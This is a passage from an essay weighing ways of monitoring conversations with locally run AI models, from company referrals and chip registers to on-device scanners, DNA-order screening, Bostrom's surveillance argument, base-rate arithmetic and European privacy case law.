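OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a report. O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the banned account to the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders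 cannot tell how much its reporting has increased. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year. Police may now learn of conversations more often through the company's own reports than through government requests.

Most enforcement does not concern planned killings. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June for every kind of breach, including use from countries the company does not serve. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 of the appeals, or about 11%. Since most banned users did not appeal, this rate does not measure how often the company was wrong. Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, which is much easier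 than deciding whether a paragraph is a plan, a story or an outburst.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes news reports of a case closer to Ines's. A woman in Florida told Anthropic's Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home and charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa does not think Anthropic should have kept quiet, but objects that it has not published its threshold for calling the police.

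If she had typed the same words into a model on her laptop, no company would have seen them. Local use removes the automatic checks, the reviewers, the bans and the referrals. A government that wanted to replace them would have to get its information elsewhere, and the possible sources differ greatly in how much they reveal.

### Reporting by chips and registers of hardware

Several researchers have proposed building reporting into the chips that run AI. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that data-centre chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training. Inspectors could then check the snapshots against the owner's account of how the chips were used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed mechanisms on such chips that could help enforce export rules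 or licences. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export.

None of these systems would read anyone's conversations. A location check reveals where a chip is, and Shavit's snapshots concern the training of very large models. A similar mechanism in a home computer might report that its graphics card had run a large model for three hours. The card would process the conversation only as lists of numbers, which other software turns back into sentences. But a record of when Ines talks to her model would still reveal something about her, such as which nights she cannot sleep.

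A register of chips would collect less information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, discusses an international register of who holds advanced AI chips, and recommends that governments leave consumer hardware out. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. It would require registration and monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

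An RTX 5090, the gaming card that can run a 30-billion-parameter model, has less than half the computing power of one H100. By a rough count, the eight-processor server that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs would fall just above the limit. So even people who think humanity's survival is at stake have proposed a rule that would exempt Ines's laptop and cover the machines that run the most dangerous open-weight models. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies, which rent out such machines, check the identity of their largest customers, much as banks do.

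### Scanning by the operating system or the model's software

An operating system can monitor what people type much more easily than a chip can. Microsoft's Recall, an opt-in feature on some Windows laptops, takes frequent screenshots and makes the text in them searchable, though it keeps them on the device. A government could require a similar program to look for signs of a planned attack and report them.

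No government appears to have proposed monitoring conversations with local models. The closest proposals are plans, including Apple's, to scan photos and messages for child abuse material. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical experts from British intelligence, argued in 2022 that such scanning could be made safe enough to deserve further work.

The program that runs the model could also monitor how it is used. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, an open-weight model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. A developer can combine such a filter with a chatbot to withhold dangerous answers without reporting them to anyone. Apple's Communication Safety similarly blurs nude pictures on children's phones without notifying Apple.

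Whether a monitoring tool blocks or reports matters a great deal to Ines. Suppose she remembers an old quarrel and writes that she could have poisoned her brother. A filter might stop the model from continuing, which would be annoying and perhaps hurtful. A reporting scanner might send the entry to a stranger, who would have to decide whether a woman with a failing memory was confessing to something. A filter could still tamper with her thinking if it secretly changed answers, so it would at least have to show her when it had withheld one.

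### Copiers and 3D printers

Many colour copiers already block the copying of banknotes. They detect features of the design, such as a pattern of small rings that the computer scientist Markus Kuhn named the EURion constellation in 2002. Photoshop and other image programs contain detection software supplied by a group of central banks. The group says the software cannot track how anyone uses a computer. By contrast, some colour laser printers print faint yellow dots on each page that encode the printer's serial number and often the time, so that investigators can trace any page, including a political leaflet.

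The copier's banknote check is easy to accept because it affects only people who try to copy money, whereas the yellow dots affect everyone who prints anything. A scanner for conversations could not be as narrow as the banknote check. A banknote has a fixed design that hardly anyone has a good reason to reproduce, but a question about poison can be worded in many ways and asked for many innocent reasons.

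A closer comparison is a law New York enacted in May 2026, which will require 3D printers sold in the state to compare each design with a database of known firearm parts and refuse those that are too similar. *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* (Syracuse Law Review) explains that an expert panel will recommend how to do this and that the requirement is due to begin in 2029, or later if the panel decides that it is not yet feasible. California followed with Assembly Bill 2047, which the governor signed on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the law's main requirement cannot start until the standards body ASTM acts, and that existing machines are exempt.

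Both states have laws, but neither yet requires a printer to block anything. Supporters are trying to address a serious problem. Lieb (2026), writing for the Associated Press, reports that American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes and submitted them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023, though nobody counted how many were printed. A company that sells shape-matching software told Lieb that the technology was mature. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replied that harmless objects can look like gun parts. An S-shaped wall hanger, for example, resembles a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Mir also worried that sending designs to a server for checking would expose people's private work.

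Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, goes further and predicts that ASTM will never issue a standard, because gun parts often have the same shapes as other parts. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier makes a more general objection. He sympathizes with the aim but compares the New York plan to copy protection, which also tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things.

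A language model is even more general than a printer, so the wall-hanger problem would be worse for a filter on a model. A printer's filter checks a shape that someone is about to turn into an object, whereas software that checks Ines's conversations would examine her reasoning while she was still doing it. In most cases, that reasoning would have no effect outside the room.

### Checks on orders and searches of suspects

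Anyone who wants to kill with a poison or a virus has to obtain materials, so biosecurity researchers put much of their effort into the companies that make DNA to order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which the industry set up in 2009, compare ordered sequences with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen orders, but this policy did not bind private buyers. A May 2025 executive order required officials to revise the policy.

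DNA orders can be screened while revealing very little about honest customers. SecureDNA, a system built by an international group of scientists, uses cryptography to check an order without showing the customer's sequence to whoever runs the check. Controls on chemicals are older. In Britain, members of the public need a licence for the most dangerous poisons, and sellers must report suspicious purchases.

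Checks on what people buy work the same way whether the buyer planned the purchase with a hosted model, a local one or a library book. But they have no equivalent for computer crime, because someone who attacks a hospital's network may not need to order anything. The closest substitute is better defence, such as fixing software flaws faster.

Police can also get a warrant to search a named suspect's computer. The search can reveal as much as a scanner would, and possibly more, since officers can read the whole disk. But it covers one person at a time, and police must first convince a judge with evidence from outside the machine. In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on the most intrusive form of search, in which officials secretly break into a computer. It allowed this only with a judge's approval and factual evidence of a concrete danger to something of overriding importance, such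 as people's lives. Officials must also avoid collecting material from the "core area" of private life where they can, and delete any they do collect.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for pervasive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make one in a kitchen. Many cities would have been destroyed even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy one.

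His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. There is no reliable way to solve serious problems of coordination between states.
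3. People's motives vary so widely that some of them would act destructively even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers surveillance as a way to change the first feature. He imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and alerts an officer if the wearer seems to be preparing something terrible. Bostrom is aware of how this sounds. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, and he warns that a state that builds such a system risks "turnkey totalitarianism" even if it never intends to use the system for repression.

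Bostrom's argument covers only a small part of the local-model debate, because it concerns devastation, by which he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Fraud, ransomware and abuse images fall far below that, and so does a poisoning that kills hundreds of people. An engineered pandemic could reach it, but the argument then holds only if ordinary people could make one and no narrower control would stop them. Bostrom himself suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could do all DNA synthesis, which would be much less intrusive than a camera around everybody's neck.

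Critics mostly attack the remedy. In 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres argued in the magazine Aeon that once people weigh rights against the whole future of humanity, they can justify almost any measure, and cited Bostrom's surveillance system as an example. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), objected that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars was deciding which dangers and remedies counted. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in 2008 that a stable totalitarian world government would itself be a global catastrophe, and that better surveillance would help it last. His argument is the most damaging because he accepts Bostrom's concern for the very long term. If a pandemic and a permanent tyranny would both be disasters, the size of the stakes isn't by itself a reason to favour surveillance.

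### Twenty dangerous users among twenty million

However high the stakes, a scanner has to identify the right people. Suppose that 20 million people use local models and 20 of them are planning a mass killing. A scanner flags 95% of those 20 and 0.1% of everyone else. The police could scan the data of all 20 million users, or only that of 2,000 people they already have individual reasons to suspect, including the same 20.

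| | Everyone | People already under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 20,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous people among them | 20 | 20 |
| True alarms | 19 | 19 |
| False alarms | About 20,000 | About 2 |
| Share of alarms that are true | About 1 in 1,000 | About 9 in 10 |

The scanner is equally accurate in both cases, but the results differ because one person in a million is dangerous in the first group and one in a hundred in the second. For half of the alarms to be true when the police scan everyone, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a million, instead of one in a thousand (0.1%).

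After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched for terrorist "sleepers" who were living quietly as students. In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, they gathered records on about 5.2 million people and filtered them by age, sex, studies, religion and country of birth, which left about 11,000. The search found no sleepers. In 2006 the Constitutional Court held that police could use this method only if there was a concrete danger, and that the general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not enough.

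The worked example understates the relative value of mass scanning because it assumes that ordinary police work has already done most of the work of finding the 20 dangerous people by putting them all among the 2,000 suspects. If only five of them had aroused suspicion, the targeted search would find about five and miss 15. People who plan alone and tell nobody are especially likely to escape suspicion.

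It also leaves out human review. If trained reviewers could clear 99% of the false alarms, the police would have about 200 innocent people to investigate, which is manageable. But strangers would still have read the private conversations of 20,000 people, and reviewers can also dismiss a true alarm, as happened when staff discussed the Tumbler Ridge account. False alarms would also accumulate over time. A scanner that wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of innocent users each month would flag about 240,000 of them at least once in a year.

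Most importantly, the example leaves out how much harm a single miss could do. Suppose each of the 20 has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. They would kill 2,000 people on average, and a scanner that led the police to 19 of the 20 could save about 1,900. Many people would think that worth 20,000 mistaken readings. If each had only a one in 100,000 chance, the scanner would save about two lives on average for the same number of mistakes. The base rates are the same in both cases, so the example cannot settle the question without evidence about what a person with a local model can do. The 95% figure is also an assumption, because no one has tested a scanner on people planning mass murder with local models, and there are too few such people to test one on.

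### Applying the test to Ines and the poisoner

A measure amounts to reading someone's thinking if a person or a program interprets what they have typed. Horiuchi's proposal usefully guards against relabelling by covering an output that serves as evidence of what people intend, even if its maker calls it a "risk" or "propensity" score. Other measures limit what people can do with a model, or respond to what they buy and do.

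| Measure | What it acts on | Effect on Ines | Effect on the poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip reporting or registration for large servers | Capability | None | Matters only if he uses a server |
| Registration of home computers | Ownership | Her name joins a list of millions | So does his |
| Scanner that reports | Thinking | Software reads her journals, and officials may too | May expose him early |
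| Filter that blocks and does not report | Capability, by interpreting what users type | Refuses some innocent requests | Refuses some dangerous ones |
| Checks on DNA and chemical orders | Materials and conduct | None | May expose him when he buys supplies |
| Warrant | One suspect's thinking and conduct | None without evidence against her | Police may read his log |

Requiring people to register home computers would be disproportionate. The register would include most of the population, and police cannot infer what people intend from the fact that they own a laptop. Requiring operators of large servers to file reports is better suited to its aim, because the worrying hacking results come from models that need servers of that size, and few private individuals own such servers. Universities and newspapers run them too, so the rules would still need to limit what the reports contain and who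 can see them.

A scanner that reports might be suited to finding the poisoner, but it is harder to show that it is necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would do. The poisoner has to get his ingredients from somewhere, and a seller's report could lead to a warrant without anyone having read Ines's journals. A government would have to show that such checks leave a serious gap that it cannot close by improving them. It would have a stronger case for crimes that need no supplies, such as cyberattacks, but most of those cause repairable damage, which makes universal scanning harder to justify at the last step of the proportionality test.

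That step weighs the benefit against the harm. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found fault with Britain's interception of international communications but accepted that states may intercept in bulk if they have strong safeguards at every stage. A government could cite that ruling to defend a scanner, but the ruling concerned messages that people had sent to each other across networks, while a scanner on a laptop would examine what they had told nobody. There would be about a thousand false alarms for every true one, so people like Ines would suffer nearly all of the harm.

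A filter that blocks without reporting is easier to defend, especially if the developer includes it voluntarily and users can see when it acts. If a law required such a filter, the filter would have to make few enough errors that nurses and novelists could still work. Checks on orders for dangerous materials are the easiest to defend as proportionate, because they don't burden Ines and they affect the poisoner when he begins to act on his plan.

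Warrants are also proportionate, although they let police read a person's thoughts. In 1989, Germany's Constitutional Court decided a case similar to the poisoner's, in which a man convicted of murder objected that the trial court had used his private notes. The judges split four to four on whether the notes belonged to the inviolable core of private life, so his complaint failed. The four who allowed the evidence reasoned that he had put his thoughts on paper and that their content bore on a grave crime against someone else. Ines's entries about her brother have no such connection, so under this reasoning she would have a much stronger claim to keep them unread, even if police had seized her laptop for some other reason.

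### If the catastrophe is large enough

People who would accept scanning can grant most of this and still object. Ordinary policing tolerates some misses because a society can survive a murder. They can argue that if one miss could start a pandemic that killed millions, 20,000 mistaken readings would be acceptable, and that airports already search every passenger although almost none of them is dangerous. They can add that a scanner designed in advance, with oversight by judges, published error rates and a ban on using its results for lesser crimes, would be better than whatever a frightened parliament passed in the week after an attack.

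This is a good argument about how proportionality works, since a qualified right can give way if enough lives are at stake. But it also depends on three factual claims: that someone at home with a local model could cause such a catastrophe, that checks on materials would miss him, and that the scanner would catch him. The laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit from models, screening of DNA orders could clearly be improved, and nobody has shown that a scanner could recognize such a person. If the evidence on all three changed, a defender of a qualified right would have to reconsider.

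### Whether any scanning could be acceptable

Opponents of all such scanning can argue that some powers are too dangerous to judge case by case, without claiming that privacy outweighs any number of lives. The law already treats torture this way. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), police had threatened a kidnapper with pain to try to save an eleven-year-old boy, who was already dead. The European Court of Human Rights held that the threat violated an absolute prohibition, whatever the officers' motives.

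Governments tend to think their own emergency justifies an exception, and they could make a scanner on every computer search for dissent just by changing the list of what it looks for. The scanner would also be harder to campaign against and repeal than a register of chips, because its opponents would have to work out their case on computers it was reading.

The comparison with torture is limited because torture does terrible harm to its victim every time, while most people would never notice a scanner that worked as promised. Defenders of an absolute rule must also address a world like Bostrom's, in which anyone could destroy a city from a kitchen. They can answer that governments in such a world should control the materials or the technology, however inconvenient that is, before reading everyone's private writing. If those controls were certain to fail, defenders would have to accept the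 destruction of cities to keep the rule, and few of them would. The rule is more convincing for the governments that exist than for every possible world.
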